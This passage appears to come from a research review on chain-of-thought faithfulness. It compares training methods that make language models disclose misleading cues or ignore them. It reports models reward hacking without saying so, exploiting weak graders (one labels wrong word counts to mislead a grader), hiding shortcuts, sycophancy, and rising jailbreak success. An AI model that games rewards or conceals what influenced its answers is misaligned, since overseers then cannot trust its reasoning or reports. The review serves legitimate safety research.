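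Such a test would matter most on easy questions, which the model could answer without its reasoning. A dependence reward has the most to add on these questions, but they are also where the model can most easily pretend to need its reasoning, by holding back an answer it already has. On hard questions the model has no such answer to hold back, but the outcome reward may already be enough there, as it was on the hardest MATH problems.

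## The case for rewarding models that say which cue they used

Rewards for dependence, such as CRoS, raise disclosure only as a by-product, if at all. Supporters of disclosure rewards expect that cues will sometimes sway any model, because developers can't remove every misleading remark from prompts or every flaw from a training reward. They want the model to at least say when a cue decided its answer, so that the reader can discount the answer, ask again without the cue, or repair the reward that taught the model to follow it.

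Researchers can train a model to disclose the cues it used without deciding which cues deserve trust. A model that defers to professors can keep deferring to them, as long as it says so. The researchers do need to know whether a cue influenced the answer, which they can find out by removing the cue and asking again.

### Predicting the answer without the cue

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, build a training method on this check. They call a chain of thought faithful if it lets a reader predict how the model would answer a changed prompt. With cues, the method (CST) works as follows:

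1. Add a cue to a question, such as a user's opinion or a leaked answer key. The changed prompt is the same question without the cue.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record its answers.
3. Show a second model, the simulator, the cued prompt with the first model's reasoning and answer. Ask it to predict the answer to the prompt without the cue. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
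4. If the prediction is wrong, have an untrained copy of the first model rewrite the reasoning, for instance to state that the cue changed the answer. Allow up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model on the accepted and rejected reasoning, then repeat from step 2 for up to six rounds.

Let $(r^+, y^+)$ be accepted reasoning with its answer and $(r^-, y^-)$ a rejected pair. Leaving out a small constant for numerical stability, the training loss for a prompt $x$ is

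$$L = -R\,\log p(r^+, y^+ \mid x) \;-\; 0.4\,R\,\log\big(1 - p(r^-, y^- \mid x)\big).$$

Lowering the first term makes the accepted text more probable, and lowering the second makes the rejected text less probable. The weight $R$ rises to 5 when the simulator is right with the reasoning but wrong with the answer alone, or the reverse. A simulator that sees only the answer rarely predicts that a cue changed it, so when a cue did change the answer, helpful reasoning usually gets the extra weight.

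Most cues don't change the answer, so a simulator could be accurate most of the time by always predicting no change. Hase and Potts therefore report the G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

Recall is the share of cue-changed answers for which the simulator predicts a change, and specificity is the share of unchanged answers for which it predicts none. The G-mean is the square root of their product, so a recall of 50% and a specificity of 98% give a G-mean of 70%. If the reasoning always included a claim that the cue influenced the answer, and the simulator therefore always predicted a change, recall would be 100% but specificity and the G-mean would be 0. Xiong and colleagues' monitorability score, described earlier, is the same product without the square root.

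Training raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues that point to an answer, on MMLU questions with two options. On four other sets of questions, gpt-oss-120b gained 31 to 48 points. A simulator that saw only the answers scored about the same before and after training, so the improvement came from the reasoning. When Hase and Potts described the test to Qwen in the prompt, its G-mean rose by only 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

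In one example, a user asks whether a woman was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion but argued that the act was rude and probably not immoral, as if it would have said no anyway. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The simulator could now predict that, without the user's remark, the model would answer yes.

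### How far the training carries over

Hase and Potts trained models on six kinds of cue and kept six others for testing. On the unfamiliar cues, G-mean rose from 35% to 70% for Qwen3-235B-A22B and from 35% to 61% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The effect also carried over to new subjects. After training on MMLU, gpt-oss-20b improved from 25% to 72% on medical examination questions.

Rewriting the reasoning contributed much of this. Hase and Potts compared it with reinforcement learning that used the same measure of faithfulness and sampled eight chains per question, but had no rewriting step. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach the same score. On unfamiliar cues, the model reached 81% with rewriting but levelled off at around 67% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lengthened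 the average chain from 137 words to 187, whereas the average with rewriting was 133. Reinforcement learning can reward a disclosure only if the model happens to write one, and longer chains are more likely to contain one.

The method largely failed on cues that point away from an answer, such as a code comment that marks an option "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". These cues changed Qwen3-235B-A22B's answers almost as often as the others (18% compared with 22%), but training raised the G-mean only from 53% to 57%. The test used the same four cues as the training, and the model had learned its training examples perfectly, so unfamiliar cues can't explain the failure. Hase and Potts suspect the cause is language models' known trouble with negation.

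Gains were also small when the changed prompt was a related question written by a language model, for example one that asked for the "least" where the original asked for the "most". The simulator's accuracy did not rise on MMLU and rose by about 2 points on other datasets. In another variant, the cue appeared only in the changed prompt, so the model had to guess which cue to discuss and describe in advance how it would affect its answer. CST therefore seems to teach a model to report the influence of something it can identify in the prompt. It may help little with the kind of bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found in reversed comparisons, where the prompt contains no hint to name.

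Even a cue that is present may be harder to disclose in ordinary use than in these tests. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) measured how often the reasoning of 15 models stated a commitment to act on a preference. All 15 did so less often when the preference came from a tool's output than from the user's message, and less often when the prompt implied the preference than when it stated it. More reasoning effort raised the rates for the gpt-oss models but did not close either gap. The explicit prompt cues used in most disclosure training may therefore be the easiest to disclose.

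### Disclosure under a faulty reward

Anthropic's model learned from a faulty reward to follow hints, mostly without mentioning them. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), which is meant to prepare a model for such a reward before it encounters one.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small non-reasoning model, MMLU questions with and without a wrong cue. When the cue changed Llama's answer and Llama didn't say so, Claude 4 Sonnet minimally edited Llama's reasoning from the prompt without the cue so that it credited the cue and ended in the cued answer. When the cue didn't change the answer, the training example was Llama's unedited reasoning from the prompt without the cue. They then trained Llama to imitate these examples.

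VFT used two of the cues from Chua and Evans's hint test, the black square and the planted earlier answer. The next stage trained the model with GRPO on seven kinds of cue, including those two. The reward did not depend on whether the model disclosed the cue. On cued prompts, which made up 90% of the data, the model got a reward of 1 for the wrong answer named by the cue, and on the rest it got 1 for the right answer.

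Turpin and colleagues measured undisclosed reward hacking by multiplying how often models followed the cue by the share of those cases in which they didn't disclose it, as in the earlier estimates for CRoS and REMUL. They compared VFT with both no preparation and consistency training, which teaches models to ignore cues. The table covers only the five kinds of cue not used in VFT.

| Preparation | Disclosure before GRPO | Disclosure after GRPO | Undisclosed hacks before GRPO | Undisclosed hacks after GRPO |
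|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

After GRPO, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time, so VFT made the hacking visible without reducing it. Consistency training made the model better at resisting the cues at first, but training on the faulty reward undid that resistance, and the model then almost never mentioned the cue.

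Disclosure rose from 43% to 94% even though GRPO did not reward it. Turpin and colleagues suggest that VFT taught the model to exploit the cue openly, and that GRPO then reinforced this behavior. If a response notes that the hint points to C and then answers C, GRPO reinforces the admission along with the answer. The model without VFT rarely admitted using the hint, so GRPO mostly reinforced copying it without saying so.

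The effect was weaker for cues that GRPO had not rewarded. In a second run, Turpin and colleagues left three kinds of cue out of the GRPO stage. The VFT model still came to follow those cues 72% of the time and disclosed them 74% of the time. Its rate of undisclosed hacks was 15%, compared with 63% for the unprepared model. Turpin and colleagues acknowledge that the cues resemble one another. The model might therefore not disclose an exploit that is less like them.

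The quality of the disclosures declined as well. After VFT, most of them named both the cued answer and the one the model would otherwise have given. After GRPO, many mentioned only that a hint pointed to C. The judge counted these as disclosures, but a reader can't tell from them whether the answer would have been different without the hint. CST is stricter here, because the simulator has to predict the answer the model would otherwise have given. When Hase and Potts applied both methods to gpt-oss-120b, VFT raised the G-mean by 5 points and CST by 27. They didn't then train the models on a faulty reward, which is the setting Turpin and colleagues designed VFT for.

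### A confession with its own reward

If one score covers both the quality of a model's answer and the honesty of its explanation, the model may score higher by hiding a shortcut, as GPT-4o's ratings in Chua and Evans's experiment suggested.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the answer. After the model answers, a system message asks for a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. Neither that score nor admitting a breach affects the reward for the answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and still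 keep the proceeds of what they did.

In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model, a version of GPT-5 Thinking, wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. These labels could mislead a grader that didn't count the words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which scored higher with the weak grader but lower with a stronger one. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed in nearly all cases where it had not complied. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince the grader. This may not hold when the grader can't check the model's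 account. A plausible but false "nothing to report" could then receive as much reward as an honest admission, and a more capable model might be better at judging when the grader would accept it.

The probability that the model failed to comply and then didn't confess averaged 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. As worded, this is a share of all responses, not just the bad ones. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or an error the model didn't notice.

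Confessions remained effective when the model answered without any chain of thought. This is useful if future models stop reasoning in readable text, but it also means an honest confession doesn't show that the chain of thought is faithful.

The rewards are separate, but both update the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that training for honest reports could therefore affect the model's ordinary performance. It instead trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Sharing weights may also help, because honesty learned in one setting can carry over to another. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and found them more likely to confess hidden objectives under questioning, even when pressured in the prompt to conceal them.

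### Mentioning every cue

A model could also learn to claim that every cue influenced it, which would make its claims uninformative. Detecting this requires testing cases where the cue made no difference.

CST's reward penalizes false claims of influence, because they lead the simulator to the wrong prediction. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and Potts raised gpt-oss-120b's recall from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. This is strong evidence that the model wasn't mentioning cues indiscriminately, at least for cues of this kind.

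A model could still make its claims true by following cues more often. The extra weight in the loss encourages this because it favours examples in which the model follows a cue and says so. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the larger models following cues at roughly the same rate. They warn that a higher weight can raise that rate, while a lower one can reduce it and still improve the simulator's accuracy.

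Turpin and colleagues ran a similar check on VFT. Before GRPO, the model avoided false claims in 97% of cases where an unfamiliar cue had not changed its answer. They then tracked balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity (chance is 50%). It started at 68%, peaked at 77% during GRPO and fell to 57% as the model came to mention the cue almost every time. By then the model was also following the cue almost every time, so mentioning it was nearly always accurate. Results from the final model therefore don't show whether disclosure would remain selective under a reward with fewer flaws.

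VFT also led to some odd statements on prompts without cues. Some responses mentioned noticing what the model's "data indicates", or being biased towards one of the first options. Turpin and colleagues couldn't tell whether these statements were made up or described a real bias towards options near the top of the list.

For confessions, OpenAI counted false admissions as well as misses, and describes both kinds of error as mostly honest confusion. The 4.4% figure covers only misses, so a model that confessed to everything would score a perfect 0%. The main safeguard against this is the reward model, which scores the confession's accuracy and should penalise an invented breach if it can detect one.

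Indiscriminate mention of cues is easier to see in a method that involves no training. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) separately averaged a model's internal activations over responses that mentioned a cue and responses that did not. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector. Adding it to the activations while the model writes should push the model towards mentioning cues. Because the weights don't change, the method can't train a model to hide its reasoning.

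Steering worked reliably on only the largest of three small models, Gemma-3 12B, and mainly on MMLU. On that benchmark, steering Gemma-3 12B raised the share of responses that mentioned a professor's wrong suggestion from 62% to 89%. Among responses that chose the suggested option, the share that didn't mention the professor fell from 31% to 5%. The share choosing that option rose only from 32% to 35%, so steering did not simply make the model follow the cue more.

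But these figures also imply that steering raised mentions of the professor from 59% to roughly 86% of the responses that did not choose the suggested option. Nguyen and colleagues report that on GPQA, most of the extra mentions were in responses that had not used the cue. These mentions aren't necessarily false, because the judge checked only whether a response mentioned the cue, not whether it claimed the cue had influenced the answer. The results show that steering made the model mention the cue more often, but not that it taught the model to identify when the cue mattered.

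### Honest about a wrong answer

Disclosing a cue does not by itself make an answer more correct. In one example from Hase and Potts, the question is how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a comment in the prompt marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply asserted that this was the answer. After training, it worked out that the pull would double and wrote that the marked answer "seems wrong physically", but still chose it.

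The accuracy figures are consistent with this. CST usually changed accuracy on questions without cues by no more than 1 or 2 points. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on such questions fell from 73% to 70% after VFT and to about 63% after GRPO, compared with 65% for the model without preparation.

The benefit depends on what people do with the disclosure. They can reject responses in which the model admits to following a cue, or use the admissions to find and fix the flaw in the reward. In the Mars example, a reader could recover the right answer from the reasoning. But Young found that models disclose less in their answers than in their reasoning, so a user who sees only the answer may learn nothing.

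Training for disclosure could also increase reward hacking. Turpin and colleagues used exploits so simple that every model found them, but they warn that a habit of discussing reward hacks could lead a model to discover a complex exploit, one it has to work out in writing, that it would otherwise have missed.

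## The case for training models to ignore cues

Supporters of consistency training would rather prevent a wrong hint from changing a model's answer than have the model disclose the hint's influence. They think the answer should depend only on the problem, and that a model that ignores the hint has no hidden influence to disclose.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, treat unfaithful reasoning as a form of inconsistency. In one example, GPT-3.5 reasons that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants and picks option A. When the prompt is biased towards option B, it reasons instead that oil can break down and add nutrients. Either argument looks reasonable alone, but someone who read the first would not expect the second. If the model reasoned the same way in both cases, its explanation would be a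 better guide to its behaviour.

Consistency training uses the model's behaviour without the cue as the target, so it needs no answer key and no judge of the reasoning. The methods differ in which part of that behaviour they train the model to match.

### Matching the words

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the method Chua and colleagues introduced, matches the whole response. The untrained model writes a response $y$ to a question $x$. A program then adds a cue to the question, and the model learns to write $y$ in reply to this new prompt, $x_{\text{cue}}$, by minimising

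$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\log p(y \mid x_{\text{cue}}).$$

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, half of them with a chain of thought. The only cue they used was a user's suggestion, worded in many ways, that some option might be right. They picked the option at random, so the suggestion was sometimes correct.

They then measured how much more often the model picked a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. The table gives this difference in percentage points. The control model was trained on its own responses to prompts without cues.

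| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (the training cue) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Misleading outcomes of bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Planted earlier answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
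| Order of two responses | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average without the training cue | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the training cue by 86% and the effect of the other cues by an average of 37%. The control reduced the effect of the other cues by 12%, so the cued prompts account for most of that improvement but not all of it. Varying the wording of the suggestion also helped, since the average reduction for the other cues was only 20% with a single version.

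The method barely helped when the prompt included an argument for a wrong option, perhaps because the model copies flawed steps from the argument. It did no better than the control when the cue was the order of two responses, which adds no text to the prompt for the model to ignore.

BCT also reduced the kind of reasoning that would be hard to catch with a process reward. Before training, 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU questions made a coherent argument for the wrong answer that the cue suggested. After training, 15.1% did.

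### Matching the internal computation

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train a model to have the same activations when it reads a prompt with a misleading cue as when it reads the prompt without one. To test whether this could work, they first took Gemma 2 2B and, while it read a question with a user's wrong suggestion, replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

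Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model to produce such activations itself. If $h_{l,t}$ is the activation vector after layer $l$ at token $t$, and $h^0_{l,t}$ is the untrained model's, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \underset{l,t}{\text{mean}}\;\big\|h_{l,t}(x_{\text{cue}}) - h^0_{l,t}(x)\big\|^2.$$

The average covers only the tokens in the prompts' shared ending, because training on every position was unstable. After ACT, Gemma 2 2B avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time, so training achieved less than half the gain that overwriting did.

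Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with BCT on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its thinking mode off. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and neither made the models worse at ordinary MMLU questions. BCT protected much better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. On two tests with Gemini, an average of 5.7% of jailbreaks succeeded after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. But after BCT the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after ACT.

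Consistency training also benefits from fresh targets. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained the models on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, sycophancy results were worse than BCT's in nearly every comparison.

Attention offers a third target. As a Transformer processes a token, each of its attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far, and the weights determine how much information the head takes from each. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, want to stop a cue from diverting these weights away from the problem. Their attention consistency training (AttCT) minimises

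$$L_{\text{AttCT}} = \underset{l,h,t}{\text{mean}}\;\text{JS}\big(A_{l,h,t}(x),\,A_{l,h,t}(x_{\text{cue}})\big),$$

where $A_{l,h,t}$ is the set of weights that head $h$ in layer $l$ assigns while processing token $t$, and JS is the divergence that the CIR score also uses. A program lines up the tokens that the two prompts share.

Averaged over five models, AttCT left 1.9% of the cues' original effect on held-out examples, and Gautam and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed BCT. On the MMLU test, ACT did best and left 3%. These are large reductions for multiple-choice questions with a cue that a program can add or remove. However, none of the methods solved a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, so a model can learn to ignore nearly all the cues in one kind of test and still defer to users in another.

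### A cue that acts without appearing in the text

BCT's targets never mention the cue, because the model wrote them in response to prompts without one. The loss therefore penalises mentioning the cue as well as following it. Leaving the cue out of the reasoning may be easier to learn than answering without being influenced by it. A model that learns only to leave it out will still follow the cue, but without saying so.

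Some training examples would even fit this behaviour. When the user's random suggestion happens to match the model's original answer, the training target contains a derivation of that answer and no mention of the suggestion, so it looks just like the silent copy described in the first section.

Chua and colleagues' experiment could not reveal much about this problem, because GPT-3.5 rarely disclosed cues even before training. In a manual check of 1,040 responses that followed cues, the model mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the relevant cases before BCT and in none afterwards. Reasoning models disclose cues more often, so training could reduce their disclosure by more.

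Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, match only how often the model gives the cued answer. Their method, RMCT, samples 128 responses to each version of a question. If a share $p$ of the responses to the cued prompt give the cued answer, and a share $p_0$ of the responses to the other prompt do, each response to the cued prompt earns

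$$r = -(p - p_0)(T - p),$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 if not. If $p$ is 40% and $p_0$ is 5%, a response that gives the cued answer earns −0.21 and any other earns +0.14. GRPO then makes the cued answer less common until the two rates match. A response that says "the user prefers B, but the calculation gives C" earns as much as one that only gives the calculation, whereas BCT would discourage the remark about the user.

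Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on questions that came with an argument for a wrong option. They then tested the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with the same cue and five others. With the training cue, BCT reduced switches to the cued answer more than RMCT did. With the other five cues, the two methods did equally well on Llama, but only RMCT reduced switches on gpt-oss-20b, mainly because BCT made that model follow a planted earlier answer more often.

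The methods differed most in their effect on disclosure. Among responses that had switched to the cued answer, BCT substantially reduced mentions of the cue in both models, for the training cue and on average for the others. RMCT made gpt-oss-20b disclose the training cue less, but it did not significantly reduce disclosure of any other cue in either model, and it raised gpt-oss-20b's average disclosure of the other cues. When Imran and colleagues ran BCT without cues in the prompts, disclosure stayed close to its original rate, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the drop under BCT.

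Another explanation for the drop in disclosure, that some of the switches had nothing to do with the cue, does not fit the results well. The models answered at most about a quarter of these questions correctly, so they were often guessing and could pick the cued option by chance. If BCT removed switches that the cue caused, chance switches would make up more of those that remained, and disclosure would fall without any concealment. But RMCT reduced Llama's switches on the other cues as much as BCT did without the same drop in disclosure, and for gpt-oss-20b disclosure fell under BCT even though the average switch rate on those cues did not.

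The measure of disclosure was lenient, though. It counted any text that would make no sense without the cue, including passing references in which the model does not admit that the cue influenced it. RMCT therefore seems to preserve mentions of the cue, but not necessarily honest accounts of its effect.

RMCT worked with as few as 64 questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000. However, RMCT requires 256 sampled responses per question. Its results may also be hard to reproduce. Gupta and colleagues ran the original training code and settings twice, and their models still switched to the cued answer on about 36% and 35% of questions with the training cue, compared with 13% to 14% for the original model.

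### Making a fault consistent

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. If its original response is wrong or unsafe, BCT teaches it to repeat that response in more situations. Irpan and colleagues avoided this in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only the harmful requests that the model refused when no jailbreak was added.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when the model already has a fault. They trained faults into 108 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven training methods. Two were BCT and ACT, and the other five train a model on its own answers, for instance the one it is most confident in.

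To produce sycophancy, Africa and Mani trained models on conversations in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and is told it is right. The models then tended to confirm wrong proposals too, such as 8 for 48 and 18. Every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it, with reductions in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. Reward hacking generally became less common, and two methods reduced it in 80% of runs. These percentages don't measure the size of the changes.

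Africa and Mani expect consistency training to strengthen faults that appear reliably across samples and wordings and to weaken those that appear only occasionally. They prove a version of this for methods that select among a model's own answers. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and the model is always more confident in those than in its other answers. If the method samples three answers and selects the one the model is most confident in, that answer is sycophantic with probability $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. If the model is always less confident in its sycophantic answers, the probability is $0.4^3$, or 6%.

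However, training on the model's own outputs without any selection accounted for much of the drop in the less stable faults, and selection was not the main cause of the improvements. Selecting and refining answers contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

BCT can teach a model habits that do harm in other situations. Gautam and colleagues used it to keep a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. The training worked, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest the model had learned to stay engaged under pressure, even when it should refuse.

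### Removing the reward for following a cue

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward instead of training the model to copy its earlier behaviour. If following a cue raises the expected reward, reinforcement learning will encourage it, as with the professor in the first section, who was right 75% of the time. The paper's method, Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), therefore makes each cue point to the right answer in half the training examples and to a wrong one in the other half.

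Unlike consistency training, EIT needs an answer key. Apart from 0.1 for the correct format, the rewards are:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer that the cue names | Any other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue is wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Cue is correct | 1 | – | −0.3 |

Wang and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, reduced each to two options, and trained Qwen3-4B on them. The only training cue was a claim about majority opinion, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". They tested the model on 432 questions from other subjects with this cue and others, including authority cues, which cited experts or research, and distraction cues, which added irrelevant details about a person. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

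| Cue | Wrong cue | Correct cue |
|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | 70.1% → 83.3% | 83.8% → 91.9% |
| Authority | 73.1% → 75.6% | 82.5% → 87.9% |
| Distraction | 45.9% → 85.0% | 78.8% → 77.5% |

The benefit did not extend to the order of the options. When the right answer came second, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 40.9%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that resistance to majority opinion carries over to authority and distraction. The evidence is strong for distraction but doubtful for authority. Accuracy without any cue rose from 77.0% to 84.4%, so the model had become better at the questions themselves. A wrong authority cue lowered accuracy by 3.9 points before training and by 8.8 points afterwards. The share of answers that stayed the same when such a cue appeared rose only from 68.5% to 72.9%.

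In a separate test, correct endorsements from experts raised accuracy by 7.3 points before training and 12.7 points afterwards. Wang and colleagues take this as reassurance that the model does not reject real expertise. But under their definition of epistemic independence, the cue must not affect the answer, so a model that met the definition would gain no accuracy from an endorsement.

The balance between correct and wrong cues in training mattered. When every training cue was wrong, the model learned to treat the majority's answer as a sign of error instead of ignoring it. It kept its answer more often when the majority was wrong (84.2% of the time, up from 63.6%) but less often when the majority was right (71.2%, down from 90.4%).

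Rewarding the outcome also improved the reasoning itself more than imitation did. In a sample of 50 responses, a model trained on examples of independent reasoning claimed to be thinking independently 89% of the time but checked its answer with a calculation or logical steps only 12% of the time. Asked for the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors, it wrote that popular opinion should not influence it, then chose 100 over the correct answer, 900, without factoring either number. After EIT, 91% of responses contained a real check.

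### When a cue is right half the time

With two options, a cue that is right half the time carries no information. Excluding the format reward, the average reward for a model that always follows the cue is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0.25$. For a model that ignores the cue and is right with probability $a$, the average is $1.65a - 0.4$, which is 0.425 even if the model guesses.

But EIT's reward encourages some distrust of cues, rather than simply ignoring them. A model that always picks the option the cue does not name gets an average reward of $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.3) = 0.6$. This is better than ignoring the cue if the model would be right less than about 61% of the time without it. On a single question, the cued option is worth choosing only if the model is more than 61% sure of it. The distraction results fit this distrust, since the trained model did better when the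 cue was wrong than when it was correct, but the majority and authority results do not.

With ten options, a cue that is right half the time is useful evidence. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it multiplies the odds on the option it names by $0.5/(0.5/9) = 9$. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time without the cue. If only right answers earned a reward of 1, the expected reward would be 0.5 for following the cue and 0.3 for ignoring it. A penalty $L$ for following a wrong cue would reduce the expected reward for following to $0.5 - 0.5L$, so ignoring the cue would earn more once $L$ exceeded 0.4.

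EIT's penalty of 0.5 passes that mark, but its other terms change the sum. If the model's own errors also fall evenly on the wrong options, ignoring the cue pays

$$0.5\,\big[0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 0.3\big] + 0.5\,\Big[0.3 \times 1.5 - \tfrac{0.7}{9} \times 0.5\Big] \approx 0.25.$$

Following the cue also gives a reward of 0.25, so the two strategies tie. A model that is right less than 30% of the time would get more reward by always following the cue. A stronger model that could tell when it was guessing would get the most reward by following the cue on those questions. With ten options, the cue would be uninformative only if it were right one time in ten.

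This does not undermine the results for Qwen, because Wang and colleagues trained it with two options. They also tested it on the original ten-option questions, where the share of answers that stayed the same rose from 37.5% to 50.8% for authority cues and from 84.4% to 87.2% for majority opinion. All the cues in that test were wrong, so the test could not show what the model might lose by ignoring a useful one. Gupta and colleagues included correct cues when they tested the four consistency methods, and concluded that such training does not teach a model which cues to use.

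## The case for teaching models to judge cues

Users, documents and colleagues are often right, and a model that ignores them keeps mistakes they could have corrected. Supporters of the last view in this debate therefore want a model to use reliable cues and resist misleading ones. They object to training for resistance alone, because a model can learn to disregard correct cues along with wrong ones. In the earlier example of the patient's chart, the colleague who suggests pneumonia may have examined the patient, so a good doctor would consider the note without simply copying its diagnosis.

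To strike that balance, a model needs some sense of how often the colleague is right and how sure it already is of its own answer. If models develop that sense as they get larger, they may not need special training.

### What models can do without special training

In *Too Big to Fool*, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) found some support for this hope in models that are now old. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four open families, adding a line such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" to multiple-choice questions. They checked which answer letter each model gave the highest probability, without letting it reason first. The table gives accuracy on MMLU.

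| Model | No hint | Wrong hint | Correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 68% | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 82% | 58% | 99% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 42% | 2% | 100% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 50% | 18% | 99% |
| Phi-3 mini | 70% | 28% | 99% |
| Phi-3 medium | 76% | 41% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 25% | 99% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 68% | 35% | 99% |

A model that copied every hint would score 0% with wrong hints and 100% with correct ones, so a near-perfect score with correct hints doesn't by itself show that a model can tell good hints from bad. The smallest Gemma mostly copied the hints. The larger Llama kept most of its right answers when the hint was wrong and used the correct hint on nearly every question it would otherwise have missed, as would be expected if it weighed each hint against the information it already had.

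The results with correct hints also rule out the explanation that larger models resist wrong hints by ignoring all hints. Samsami and colleagues also told the models to pick a wrong answer on purpose, and the larger models generally followed this instruction better, except in the Gemma family. The larger models might instead have memorised the test. When the researchers deleted the questions and left only the options, nearly all the models still beat chance on MMLU, but so did a model that had certainly never seen the test, so the options themselves must contain clues to the answer. Samsami and colleagues consider memorisation an unlikely explanation but don't rule it out.

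Larger models did not resist wrong hints better on every test. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA, a wrong hint cut the larger Llama's accuracy from 42% to 3%, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 66% to 3%. On LogiQA2, a set of logic problems, the larger model lost a greater share of its accuracy than the smaller one in all four model families. All the hints had the same wording, so a model could tell a wrong one from a correct one only by using some knowledge of the answer.

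Guo and colleagues instead tested how small models respond when the prompt says outright that a hint's source is bad. Their models moved towards the hinted option even when the prompt described its source as never right. Attributing the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the named option by about 0.44 in both Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. A dog's opinion raised the log-odds by more than 2 and a professor's by more than 3, so the models did distinguish between sources, but they didn't treat the malicious one as a reason for doubt. One Gemma response treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction it had to follow, while one Qwen response identified the suggestion as a lie and chose another option.

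Warnings only partly helped. When Guo and colleagues put the professor's opinion in a retrieved web page and told the model not to rely on it, the opinion still added 1.7 to the log-odds in Qwen and 2.1 in Gemma. Yet both models moved away from an option when the professor said it was not the answer. They could use evidence against an option when the prompt stated it directly, but they did not infer such evidence from a description of the source.

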